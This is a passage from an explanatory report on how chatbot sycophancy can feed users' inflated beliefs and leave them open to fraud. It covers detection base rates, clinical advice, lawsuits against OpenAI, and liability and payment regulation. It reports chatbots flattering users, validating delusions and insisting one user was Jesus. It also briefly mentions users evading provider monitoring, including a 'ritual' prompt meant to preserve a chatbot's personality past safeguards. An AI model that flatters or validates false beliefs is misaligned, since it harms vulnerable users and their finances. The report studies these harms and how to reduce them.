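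None of these figures isolates the effect of a painful loss. People with one recorded payment may have learned from it or been less susceptible from the start. The households in the trial had not lost the payment in question, because postal inspectors had intercepted and returned it. The 17 are only those who reported a second fraud, which many people would find more embarrassing than the first.

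Caution and exposure can also increase together. Suppose the woman used to receive two fraudulent offers a year and had a 10% chance of accepting each, for an average of 0.2 losses a year. After she pays, her name goes on a list and she receives six offers a year. If the experience cuts her chance of accepting each offer to 2%, her average falls to 0.12, and the rival prediction is right. If it cuts the chance only to 5%, her average rises to 0.3, even though she is half as likely to accept each offer.

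She may also be wary of the wrong offers. She might refuse every future investor and still pay the man who says he can trace the $4,000, because he is the only one who seems to be on her side against the others.

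## Warning signs, who can see them and how often they mislead

Several people and companies could notice that the woman with the battery is in trouble before she pays. Her chatbot's provider stores the conversations about her supposedly priceless design, her bank handles the $4,000, her brother sees that she has stopped sleeping, and a doctor may hear about any of this. Each sees only part of what is happening, and each part has an innocent explanation.

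### What each observer can see

The signs below come from the cases and fraud research described so far. No study has tested them as a set on chatbot users.

| Observer | Possible signs | What the observer usually misses | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot provider | Claims about a discovery or mission that grow over weeks, then a new person who offers money and wants a fee or secrecy | Who the person is, and what they say by phone or in other apps | A founder raising money, or a novelist at work |
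| Bank | A first large payment to a new payee, especially from a retirement account or a new loan | Why the customer is paying | A car, a builder or a house deposit |
| Clinician | Grandiose ideas, little sleep, heavy chatbot use, or a request for money that the patient mentions | Anything the patient leaves out | Ambition and a stressful project |
| Family and friends | Withdrawal, a sudden resignation, borrowing, or a new backer nobody has met | The conversations and often the payment | A demanding new business |

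The provider may be able to see the most, because a user may tell the chatbot about both the discovery and the investor. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude in *Who's in Charge?*. Most of the patterns they identified in conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs escalated as the conversation went on. In one pattern, users claimed to be prophets or chosen ones and made larger claims each time the chatbot confirmed the last.

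A provider that looks for only one of the signs will miss the connection between them. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at one time searched for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for psychological distress. They were presumably looking for users who committed fraud, so they could have overlooked a user who was losing touch with reality and also losing her savings.

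Relatives may recognise a problem that the user cannot. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 accounts of harm and found that 60% of those written by relatives and other observers described a loss of insight, meaning the user was no longer aware that they might be ill. Only 22% of the accounts written by users did. Relatives may also have written about worse cases, which could explain some of the difference.

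Clinicians often see the user late or not at all. Only 55 of the 185 accounts mentioned that a health professional had seen the user. A user's psychiatric history may not give much warning either. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of health records at a large medical centre, in which 61% of the patients identified as cases were in their first episode of psychosis. Among the users who responded to Morrin and colleagues' survey themselves, 55% reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but only 8% reported a psychotic disorder.

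### How often an alert would be wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users at more than 900 million but did not revise the percentages. Together, the 0.07% estimate and the 900 million figure imply about 630,000 people a week.

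In a newer study of Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. They counted conversations in which the chatbot responded badly, while OpenAI counted people who showed symptoms, so their result does not confirm OpenAI's similar figure of 0.07%.

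Suppose a provider builds a detector that flags 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Of the 630,000 affected users, it flags 567,000. But it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 899 million, about 9 million people, so only about 6% of its alerts are correct.

OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For half of the alerts to be right, the detector would have to avoid flagging 99.94% of unaffected users.

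Existing detectors are far from that standard. Mehta and colleagues used a language model to label delusional messages, and human raters disagreed with about a third of the labels it gave to user messages. These logs came from people already known to have had delusions, so the share of wrong labels would probably be much higher among ordinary users. Human judgment is also an uncertain benchmark, since Morrin and colleagues' paired clinicians gave the same rating for delusions in only 71% of accounts.

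Measurement errors could also distort the 0.07% estimate. If OpenAI's method wrongly counted 0.03% of unaffected users as affected, they would make up more than two-fifths of the estimate. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

The proportion of correct alerts also depends on what the provider is looking for. Inflated beliefs that fall short of illness may be much more common than psychosis, though nobody has measured how common. If 1% of users held such a belief, 48% of the alerts from a detector with the same accuracy would be correct. However, many users with such beliefs would not need help.

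A second check can remove most of the false alerts if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. A second check that is equally accurate would confirm about 510,000 of the 567,000 correct alerts and only about 90,000 of the 9 million false ones, so 85% of the remaining alerts would be correct. But a second language model reading the same messages would not make independent mistakes. For example, a novelist who drafts a prophet's speeches in the first person could fool both models. A brother who knows she is writing a novel would not be fooled, but the provider has no access to what he knows.

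### Adding the stranger's offer

An inflated belief and a stranger's offer together should be a better warning of exploitation than either sign alone, though no study has tested this. The offer suggests that someone may be after the woman's money, but it doesn't make it more likely that she is ill.

A hypothetical example shows how much combining the two signs could help. Of 1 million chatbot users trying to fund an invention, 1,000 are dealing with a fake investor. Grand claims appear in the conversations of 80% of those 1,000 users and 10% of the rest. A stranger who wants a fee before paying appears in the conversations of 70% of the 1,000 and 1% of the rest.

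| Sign | Users with a fake investor | Other users | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand claims | 800 | 99,900 | 0.8% |
| Stranger who wants a fee first | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |
| Both | 560 | 999 | 36% |

The last row assumes that the two signs occur independently within each group. But someone who announces a great invention may also hear from more patent agents and promoters who charge in advance, some of them honest. If 3% of the users with grand claims but no fake investor received such an offer, the combination would produce 2,997 false alerts instead of 999, and only 16% of alerts would be right, which is still better than either sign alone.

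However, requiring both signs misses 440 of the 1,000 people with a fake investor. Some of them may be about to lose $4,000 even though they described their invention modestly. A provider could therefore give a brief warning when the fee is the only sign and reserve anything more intrusive for cases with both.

The order of events may add information. An investor who appears a week after the woman announces her discovery and asks for secrecy a week later fits the expected sequence better than an investor she has known for ten years. Nobody has measured how much using the order of events would improve the alerts.

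### When the grand claim is true

We can no longer safely assume that people are mistaken when they say an AI helped them solve a problem that had defeated experts for decades, though a few years ago they almost certainly were. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), describes a result that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted that month on the minimum spanning tree problem. The problem is to find the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Their algorithm makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades.

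The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their role was to verify, simplify and clarify them. Aaronson says this use of AI has become standard.

A detector that treated every claim of an AI-assisted breakthrough as a sign of delusion would wrongly flag these researchers. Relatives can make the same mistake. If the woman's brother tells her that chatbots can't discover anything, she can answer with real examples and may then trust him less about the investor. A fake investor can use the same examples to explain his interest in an unknown inventor.

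A more useful question is whether anyone independent has checked the claim. The checker needs the skill to find a mistake, access to the evidence and no stake in the answer. Khanna, Putterman and Song verified the AI's ideas themselves, and posting the paper let other specialists look for errors. The woman could send her test cell to a laboratory that charges the same fee whatever the result. Praise from a second chatbot that has read only her description does not count as a check on the battery, nor does a patent filing receipt or an investor's enthusiasm.

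A claim that nobody has checked may still be true, since every real discovery starts that way. If nobody has checked the claim about the battery, it makes sense to test the battery before spending more on it, whether the inventor is sound or deluded.

### Asking about an offer without starting a fight

Psychiatric Times recommends that clinicians ask patients with psychotic disorders about fraud at the first interview and periodically afterwards. Its basic questions are:

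- Has anyone asked you for money, cryptocurrency, gift cards or a fee for a job?
- Are you in a relationship, and what kind of relationship is it?
- Has anyone asked you to keep the relationship secret?
- Have you ever met the person face to face?

These questions come from clinicians' practical advice, not from a trial. They suit romance and job scams best. For a patient with an invention or a mission, a clinician could also ask whether anyone has offered to invest in it, promote it or guide it, and whether the patient has to pay first. The question about meeting face to face can give false reassurance, because some of the fake investors who targeted start-ups met the founders in restaurants.

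Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask about chatbot use whenever a patient has new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour, as routinely as they ask about drugs and alcohol. Asking both sets of questions in the same appointment would bring the two signs together without monitoring software. A clinician might learn about the battery from one answer and the $4,000 from the other.

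Psychiatric Times advises against direct or abrasive confrontation because the fraud can become part of the delusion. A patient who doesn't recognise the scam may see a challenge as control or even persecution, especially if they are already paranoid. Restricting their money or devices can make the conflict worse. The patient may then become more unwell, as Monica did during a similar conflict with her family, or withdraw from treatment. The article recommends acknowledging the patient's distress and involving trusted relatives while preserving the patient's independence.

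This advice suggests that the woman's brother should avoid discussing the battery. He could ask her who the investor is, why the investor needs $4,000 before paying her $2 million, and whether they could check the investor's identity together. But if she is about to transfer the money, he should not delay the warning in order to be gentle. He can say plainly that he thinks the fee is a fraud without calling her deluded.

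Researchers disagree about how a chatbot should handle the same conversation. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) consulted psychologists and psychiatrists to draw up seven criteria for replies to users with psychosis. Under these criteria, a reply should not validate, embellish, label or challenge a delusion. Labelling it may stigmatise the user and discourage them from seeking treatment, while challenging it may lead them to look for more evidence that they are right.

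Nicholls and colleagues, by contrast, counted challenging a delusion as a safe response in their comparison of five models. OpenAI's example of a good reply directly contradicts a frightened user's delusion with the statement that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

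A chatbot could avoid part of this dispute by questioning the fee without challenging the belief. Even that could fail one of Reese and colleagues' criteria, under which any actionable advice counts against a reply because nobody has shown that chatbots can safely advise people with psychosis. A strict reading would rule out telling the woman to keep her $4,000. That seems too cautious for fraud, where the advice is the same for everyone and a delay can cost someone their savings.

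### Evasion, privacy and the cost to real founders

An exploiter who knows which signs a provider or bank looks for can avoid them. He can move the discussion to a phone call, describe the fee as a deposit, split a $4,000 payment into ten of $400, and tell the user what to say if her bank asks about the payments.

Users may also evade monitoring, sometimes because of what they believe. James kept his plan to free ChatGPT secret so that OpenAI could not stop him. Moore and colleagues describe a user who asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted it into several conversations. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no provider monitors the conversation.

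Looking for the combination of signs is also more intrusive than looking for one. The woman might describe her discovery in March and the investor in May, so the provider would have to link her conversations and keep a record of what she seems to believe. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by having language models rate each conversation separately and then summarise groups of similar ones, so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' messages. Researchers can use this method to estimate how common a problem is, but not to warn the woman about her investor.

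Human reviewers could judge individual cases, but they would have to read private conversations. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. An inventor's conversations might also contain an unpatented design.

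A list of users with suspected inflated beliefs would be dangerous if it leaked. Mail fraudsters already buy the names of people who have paid before. With this list, a fraudster could also learn what each person believes and perhaps how much they hope to raise. No such leak is known, so the risk is speculative, but it is a reason to delete alerts quickly and store them separately from users' names.

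Reviewing every alert would be impractical anyway. At five minutes each, the 9.6 million weekly alerts in the earlier calculation would occupy about 20,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to examine.

Alternatively, users could choose in advance who should hear about a problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes such a system for concerns about self-harm. An adult user nominates a friend or relative, who must accept. If software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and trained staff review the case before anything is sent. The message gives the general reason for concern but no details of the conversation.

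The feature does not cover delusions or fraud. Extending it to them could bring in a capable guardian, perhaps the woman's brother, before she pays. But many people would not enrol, and some might nominate the person exploiting them. Someone who signed up while well might also see the alert as a betrayal if they had come to believe their family wanted to suppress the discovery.

Outside referrals would be harder to justify. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that reviewers may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that the company was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. If privacy can outweigh a police referral when someone's life is at risk, it should usually do so when the concern is a suspicious $4,000 fee.

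Much of the harm from false alerts would fall on real founders, who make ambitious claims, talk to strangers with money, sign confidentiality agreements and pay lawyers before any investment arrives. If a bank freezes a genuine payment, the founder could lose the deal. A message telling a business partner that the founder may be delusional could do lasting damage even if the provider later withdrew it. People with unusual religious beliefs could face similar treatment for describing a calling that their own community considers normal.

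The harm depends largely on what happens after the alert. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes a tiered system in an AI coaching tool that people use between therapy sessions. For lesser concerns, the tool checks in with the user and offers resources. It pauses the conversation and notifies the user's therapist only when there is a serious safety concern. General chatbots usually have no therapist to notify, but they could check in with users by asking why an investor needs money in advance.

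In the example of 1 million inventors, the combined signs identified 560 people with a fake investor and 999 without one. If a short question about the fee led one in ten of the 560 to keep their $4,000, it would save $224,000 in total. The 999 might each spend half a minute reading it, or about eight hours altogether. Freezing everyone's payments for a week might save more money, but it would also delay payments for the 999 people without a fake investor.

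## What platforms owe these users

Three companies could have interrupted the fraud against the woman with the battery: the provider of the chatbot that praised her design, the social network where the stranger found her, and the bank that sent him $4,000. Their legal duties differ. A British bank would probably have to refund her if the stranger's account was also in Britain. Social networks in Britain and the EU must act against fraud but rarely have to compensate anyone. Laws written for chatbots deal mainly with suicide, self-harm and manipulation, and largely do not cover fake investors.

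### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In November 2025, two American legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Some plaintiffs are relatives of people who died by suicide. Others, including Allan Brooks, allege that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists involuntary commitment, damaged reputations and debt among the survivors' reported harms.

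Milton reports that Brooks's lawsuit seeks damages and also demands that ChatGPT carry warnings about psychological dependency, that it automatically report delusional beliefs to a user's emergency contacts, and that an independent monitor audit OpenAI. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and promised to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress.

In February 2026, a San Francisco court consolidated twelve such cases (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Michael Lines, who sued that month, alleges that he came to believe he was Jesus, and then that the chatbot was God, while ChatGPT insisted he was not delusional,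 and that he then attempted suicide (Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026)).

Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October. One plaintiff, Mariah Hill, had longed to communicate with a dead loved one, a wish that a false medium could also exploit. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described families still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

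None of the published summaries of these suits describes an exploiter who took the user's money. The courts could decide all of these cases without ruling on whether a chatbot provider is liable for a fraud that someone else committed.

### How a claim for the $4,000 would work

If the woman sued the chatbot's provider for negligence, she would have to show that it owed her a duty of reasonable care and breached it, perhaps by releasing a model it knew to be sycophantic. She would also have to show that the breach caused her loss. Ayanian (2026) explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that in California the breach must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm. If she would have paid the stranger anyway, her claim would fail.

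She would also need a loss that tort law compensates. California courts generally reject negligence and product liability claims for lost money alone, without personal injury or property damage, although there are exceptions. A user who also suffered a breakdown would have a better chance, but one who was merely overconfident might have no claim, even if the chatbot's praise clearly led to the payment.

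Under strict product liability, she would have to prove that the product had a defect and that the defect harmed her, but not that the company was careless. A design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, make this argument about ChatGPT. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning.

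A chatbot may not legally be a product. Ayanian notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, but Bosman, Park and Robinson, in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, see courts becoming more willing to apply product law to AI. In May 2025, a federal judge let a mother's claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward, a ruling her lawyers celebrated in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). The ruling did not establish that the chatbot was defective.

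### Whether the stranger's crime lets the provider off

Even if the woman proved all of this, the provider could reply that a criminal took her money. California's standard jury instruction on this defence is the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025). It requires the provider to prove that a third party committed a crime or intentional wrong, that this happened after the provider's own conduct, and that the provider neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation in this way. A fake investor's fraud would easily meet the first two conditions, so the dispute would be about foreseeability.

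The provider has a serious case against liability. It had no dealings with the stranger, who may never have used its chatbot, and it could not have blocked them. Most people with grand plans probably never meet a fraudster, and documented cases of compound harm are scarce. One California decision quoted with the instruction treats a crime as breaking the chain of causation unless it was "a particular and foreseeable hazard" to a foreseeable class of people.

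OpenAI made a related argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, telling the court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That gunman allegedly used ChatGPT himself, so a provider would seem to have an even stronger defense when the criminal was never its customer.

The woman could answer that the provider did not need to foresee this particular stranger. California courts have adopted the principle that someone else's crime does not excuse a careless defendant if the risk of that crime was part of what made the conduct careless. Fraud against hopeful inventors is so familiar that Congress passed a law about it in 1999, and OpenAI publishes reports on scams. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses a similar argument, that the failures of language models are foreseeable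 as a class even when a specific failure is not. The paper accepts that this argument can help establish a duty of care, but argues that it does not settle how to divide the fault.

An older case shows why the exact role of the belief could matter. In *Collins v. Navistar*, someone threw concrete at a truck, and the lawsuit alleged that the truck's windscreen was defectively designed. The appeal court held that the jury instruction on third-party crime did not fit, because the thrower had not chosen the truck for its weak windscreen.

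Whether an inflated belief resembles the windscreen may depend on how the stranger chose the woman. If he sent the same offer to thousands of people, and she accepted because the chatbot had weakened her doubts, the belief failed to protect her, as the windscreen failed to stop the concrete. If he chose her because she had announced a priceless discovery, he took advantage of a situation the chatbot helped create, and the instruction fits better. This comparison is conjecture, since no court appears to have applied *Collins* to a chatbot.

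A provider's responsibility also depends on what it could have foreseen when it acted. In early 2025, few people had heard of AI-associated delusions. A provider that releases a sycophantic model in 2027 will have dozens of lawsuits and several official warnings to consider. If courts or researchers document cases of exploitation in the meantime, it will be harder for the provider to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

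The company's defense would be weakest if the woman had described the offer to the chatbot and it had encouraged her to pay. Her claim would then rest on bad advice about the fraud, and the earlier praise for her battery would matter less. A court would still have to decide whether a company knows what only its software has processed.

### Who would bear the blame

Jurors may want to blame the chatbot, which has no money and is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans written cases of harm involving AI and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system. Of the participants who passed the attention checks, 36% gave the system some of the blame in at least one case.

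The researchers then told all the participants that the system could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. One participant had first given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the system 15%. On the second attempt, the participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%. Blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure.

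In these cases the victim and the user were different people. The woman with the battery is both victim and user, so both shifts could count against her. The study included a scam, a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, but no chatbot had encouraged the victim's beliefs. The researchers also wrote the case so that the company had not contributed to the harm.

Suppose a jury finds the stranger 60% at fault for the woman's $4,000 loss, the woman 30% and the provider 10%. The stranger has disappeared, so her compensation depends on the local rules:

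| Rule | What she can recover from the provider |
|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $400 |
| Any defendant at fault can owe the whole award, less her own share | $2,800 |
| A victim with any fault recovers nothing | $0 |

In California, a victim can recover all of their financial losses from any one defendant found liable. Where the law normally limits each defendant to its own share, Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception that would make anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care liable for the full loss. This would help victims whose exploiter can't be found, but a provider could have to pay for most of a fraud to which it contributed little.

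### Regulators' letters and laws on chatbots

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They asked for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, with a commitment to changes by 16 January 2026 (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) reports that the attorneys general described sycophantic and delusional outputs as "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users, and warned that such outputs might break existing state laws. The letter creates no new duty, but it makes it harder for the companies to claim they did not know about the problem.

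Some of the states have since sued OpenAI. Eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated cases on 14 October 2026, following one from Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The complaints also cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged, and they mention delusions and some financial harms, such as poor tax advice.

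This approach could avoid much of the dispute about third-party crime, because a state that accuses a company of misleading the public does not usually have to prove what caused each user's loss. But a penalty paid to the state may not compensate the woman.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions for customer service and some other business uses. If users could mistake the chatbot for a person, the operator must tell them it is artificial. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, the operator must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can seek at least $1,000 in damages, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot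 Legislation*.

These duties would not help the woman much. She knows she is talking to an AI, and she is not suicidal. The law does not require the chatbot to correct a false valuation or question an investor, so a provider could comply fully while its chatbot assured her that the battery was worth billions.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, if the system distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator does not have to prove that the provider intended the distortion.

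The list of vulnerabilities does not include ambition, loneliness or a wish for recognition. A lasting psychotic disorder could count as a disability, while a few weeks of mania in someone previously healthy might not. The regulator would also have to show that the chatbot exploited the vulnerability, not just that a vulnerable person used it. A related ban on manipulation has no such list, but it requires subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, so it may not cover sycophancy that arose as a by-product of training.

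New EU product-liability rules apply to products released after 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product and impose strict liability for defects. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by pointing to a third party who contributed to the damage, which settles for the EU, in the victim's favour, part of what is disputed in California. The rules cover medically recognised psychological harm but not purely financial loss, so they might help a user who became ill but would not help one who only lost $4,000.

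### What chatbot providers do voluntarily

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would route some conversations showing acute distress to models that reason for longer before answering. Milton reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and that it says it cut improper responses to users in distress by 65–80%. That figure is OpenAI's own, and it measures the chatbot's replies rather than how many users were better off. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature covers only self-harm.

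Systems that look for distress may miss people with inflated beliefs. A woman who is delighted with her battery and expects $2 million for it may show no distress until her money is gone.

A chatbot could briefly warn users about upfront fees whether or not they seem distressed. Before release, providers could test whether it still gives the warning after weeks of praising the user, and whether it does so when the user asks only for help with a contract.

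### Social networks and marketplaces

The stranger usually first messages the woman through a service that the AI company doesn't run. Since March 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required social networks and other services where users share content to assess the risk of fraud, take proportionate steps to prevent it, and remove fraudulent content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

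The Act works better against public advertisements than private approaches. It covers private messages on social networks, but Ofcom's codes cannot recommend that companies automatically scan them, and the Act exempts ordinary emails and text messages. The stranger's first message may also be legal. If he writes only that he admires her battery, the network has little to detect until he asks for the $4,000, which he may do by phone.

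The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to accept reports of illegal content and suspend users who frequently post it. Marketplaces must collect and check traders' identities. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their design creates. However, the Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, and most of its platform duties concern content shared with the public. Those duties would cover the stranger's fake company page more clearly than his private messages.

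Neither law gives the woman a simple right to a refund from the network. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on payment rules under which a bank that refunded a victim could recover the money from a platform that failed to remove fraudulent content after learning of it. The rules would give platforms a financial reason to act on reports, but probably not to look for unreported fraud.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025, puts the different kinds of companies that scammers use to reach and defraud people under one law. It requires regulated businesses to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. The duties apply to an industry once the government designates it, and the government chose banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms, including social media, as the first candidates. Penalties can exceed A$50 million. A victim can seek compensation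 from a business that failed in its duties, but has no automatic right to a refund.

A shared framework suits compound harm because each company sees only a small part of it. If a bank reported that the stranger's account had received several suspicious "legal fees", the network hosting his profile could examine it before he wrote to another inventor. Chatbot providers are not among the first candidates for the framework, although users may tell a chatbot more about an offer than they tell anyone else.

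Some networks and search engines voluntarily verify financial advertisers. This makes it harder to advertise a sham fund, but it doesn't apply to a stranger who writes to one person at a time.

### Banks and other payment firms

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people tricked by a fraudster into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The sending firm can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse the claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear and specific warning about that payment.

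Neither the deduction nor the negligence exception applies if the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves from that fraud. The regulators define vulnerability broadly, to include poor health, recent life events and limited financial knowledge. A manic customer would probably qualify. It is harder to say whether a healthy inventor would qualify if she ignored a warning because a chatbot had convinced her she was a genius. She might have to describe herself as vulnerable to get her money back.

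The scheme also excludes international transfers and cryptocurrency payments, so it would not have helped the AI start-up chief executive who lost his deposit. Ordinary commercial disputes are excluded too, so it may not cover payments to a promoter who did some of the work and exaggerated the rest.

Refunds move the loss from the customer to the payment firms, but they can also reduce fraud by giving those firms a financial reason to prevent it. If the woman's bank would owe half of a £4,000 refund, making £10 phone calls to customers would save it money if the calls stopped more than one such fraud in every 200. A bank with no duty to refund would gain little from the calls except goodwill. Critics argue that customers may take less care if they expect a refund. That seems less likely for someone who is sure the investor is genuine, because she doesn't expect to need one.

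British banks may also hold a payment for up to four business days while they investigate, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A payment's size alone should not meet that standard.

American law gives customers less protection when they authorise a payment themselves, even if someone deceived them. Brokerage firms, however, must make reasonable efforts to obtain the name of a trusted contact whom they can call about possible exploitation. They may also temporarily hold payments from the account of a customer who is at least 65, or of a younger adult who cannot protect their own interests because of a mental or physical impairment. With extensions, a hold can last 55 business days.

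A broker could therefore hold a payment by a healthy 70-year-old, but could hold one by a 40-year-old inventor only if it believed the inventor was impaired. Critics fear this kind of judgement. The rules also wouldn't cover a $4,000 transfer from the woman's ordinary bank account.

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, goes furthest. If the police reasonably believe that someone is about to pay a scammer, they can order banks to restrict that person's transfers, cash withdrawals and borrowing, even if the person insists that the recipient is genuine. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can renew it up to five times. The government describes these orders as a last resort when persuasion fails. The person can ask for money for living expenses and appeal the order to the police commissioner.

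The law suits people like Jean Booth, who reported the man she had met online to the police and then sent him more money. It might also stop payments by an inventor whose chatbot has an answer to every warning. But it could wrongly block a founder whose investor is real, and an appeal to the head of the organisation that made the decision is a weak safeguard against that mistake.

### Whether these duties treat ambition as an illness

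Adults are free to spend their savings on projects that will probably fail. If companies can step in whenever someone's hopes seem excessive, they will obstruct real inventors along with deluded ones, and they may prefer customers who never attempt anything unusual. In a related complaint, recorded in California State Assembly documents on a later chatbot bill, SB 1119, a group representing start-ups said the bill would impose disproportionate costs on small companies.

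This is a good objection to measures that depend on what the user believes. It applies to Brooks's demand that ChatGPT report delusional beliefs to emergency contacts, because software would have to identify which beliefs are delusional, and most alerts would probably be wrong. Trusted Contact intrudes less because users choose in advance whether to take part.

The objection is weaker when a measure concerns the stranger. The woman knows what she is buying if she spends $4,000 testing a hopeless battery, but if she pays the fake investor, it is because he lied to her that the payment would give her access to $2 million. Stopping that payment would respect the choice she would make if she knew the facts. But nobody can be sure he is lying before she pays, so the more a measure restricts her, the stronger the evidence against him should be.

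| Measure | What should justify it | Cost to a real founder | Evidence that it reduces losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | A fee before the promised money | A minute's reading | A randomised trial of mailings to fraud victims |
| Delay | Specific reasons to suspect the recipient | A few days, and perhaps a lost deal | Individual cases only |
| Trusted contact | The user's advance consent and a serious concern | Some privacy | Weak and indirect |
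| Restriction | Strong evidence of fraud after persuasion fails | Weeks without control of their money | No controlled comparison |

Giving users information about fraud is the measure with the best evidence. The "fraud fighter" mailings kept about one household in 20 from paying another scammer. Those households had sent small sums to mail scammers, and people waiting for a $2 million investment may be harder to persuade. But the information inconveniences a real founder so little that even a small benefit could justify providing it.

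A delay gives the woman time to check the investor's identity and eases the pressure of his deadline. Elizabeth kept $700 because a cashier interrupted her. But four days might have made no difference to Booth and Josh Kern, who kept paying for months despite their doubts. How staff use the time probably matters as much as the delay. According to AARP, a Virginia Tech evaluation found that bank employees who had taken AARP's training on exploitation saved customers 16 times as much money as untrained employees. That programme concerned older customers, so the result may not hold for younger inventors.

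Trusted contacts may protect users less than the idea suggests. In the mail-fraud study, people who lived with others or often saw their families reported no fewer frauds. Kern's brother recognised the scam but still lent him the money. A trusted contact might do better with a specific warning from a bank, which relatives in these cases lacked, but this is untested.

A restriction order is the surest way to stop payments while the order is in force. If episodes last about four months, as in the Human Line survey, a single 30-day order would end while many users still believed in their discovery, but the maximum of about six months would outlast most episodes. While restricted, a user might borrow from relatives or conclude that the police were suppressing the discovery.

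None of these measures requires a diagnosis. The woman's bank can hold the $4,000 because the name the stranger gave does not match the one on his account, and release it once she shows that he is who he claims to be. The bank does not have to ask whether the battery works.
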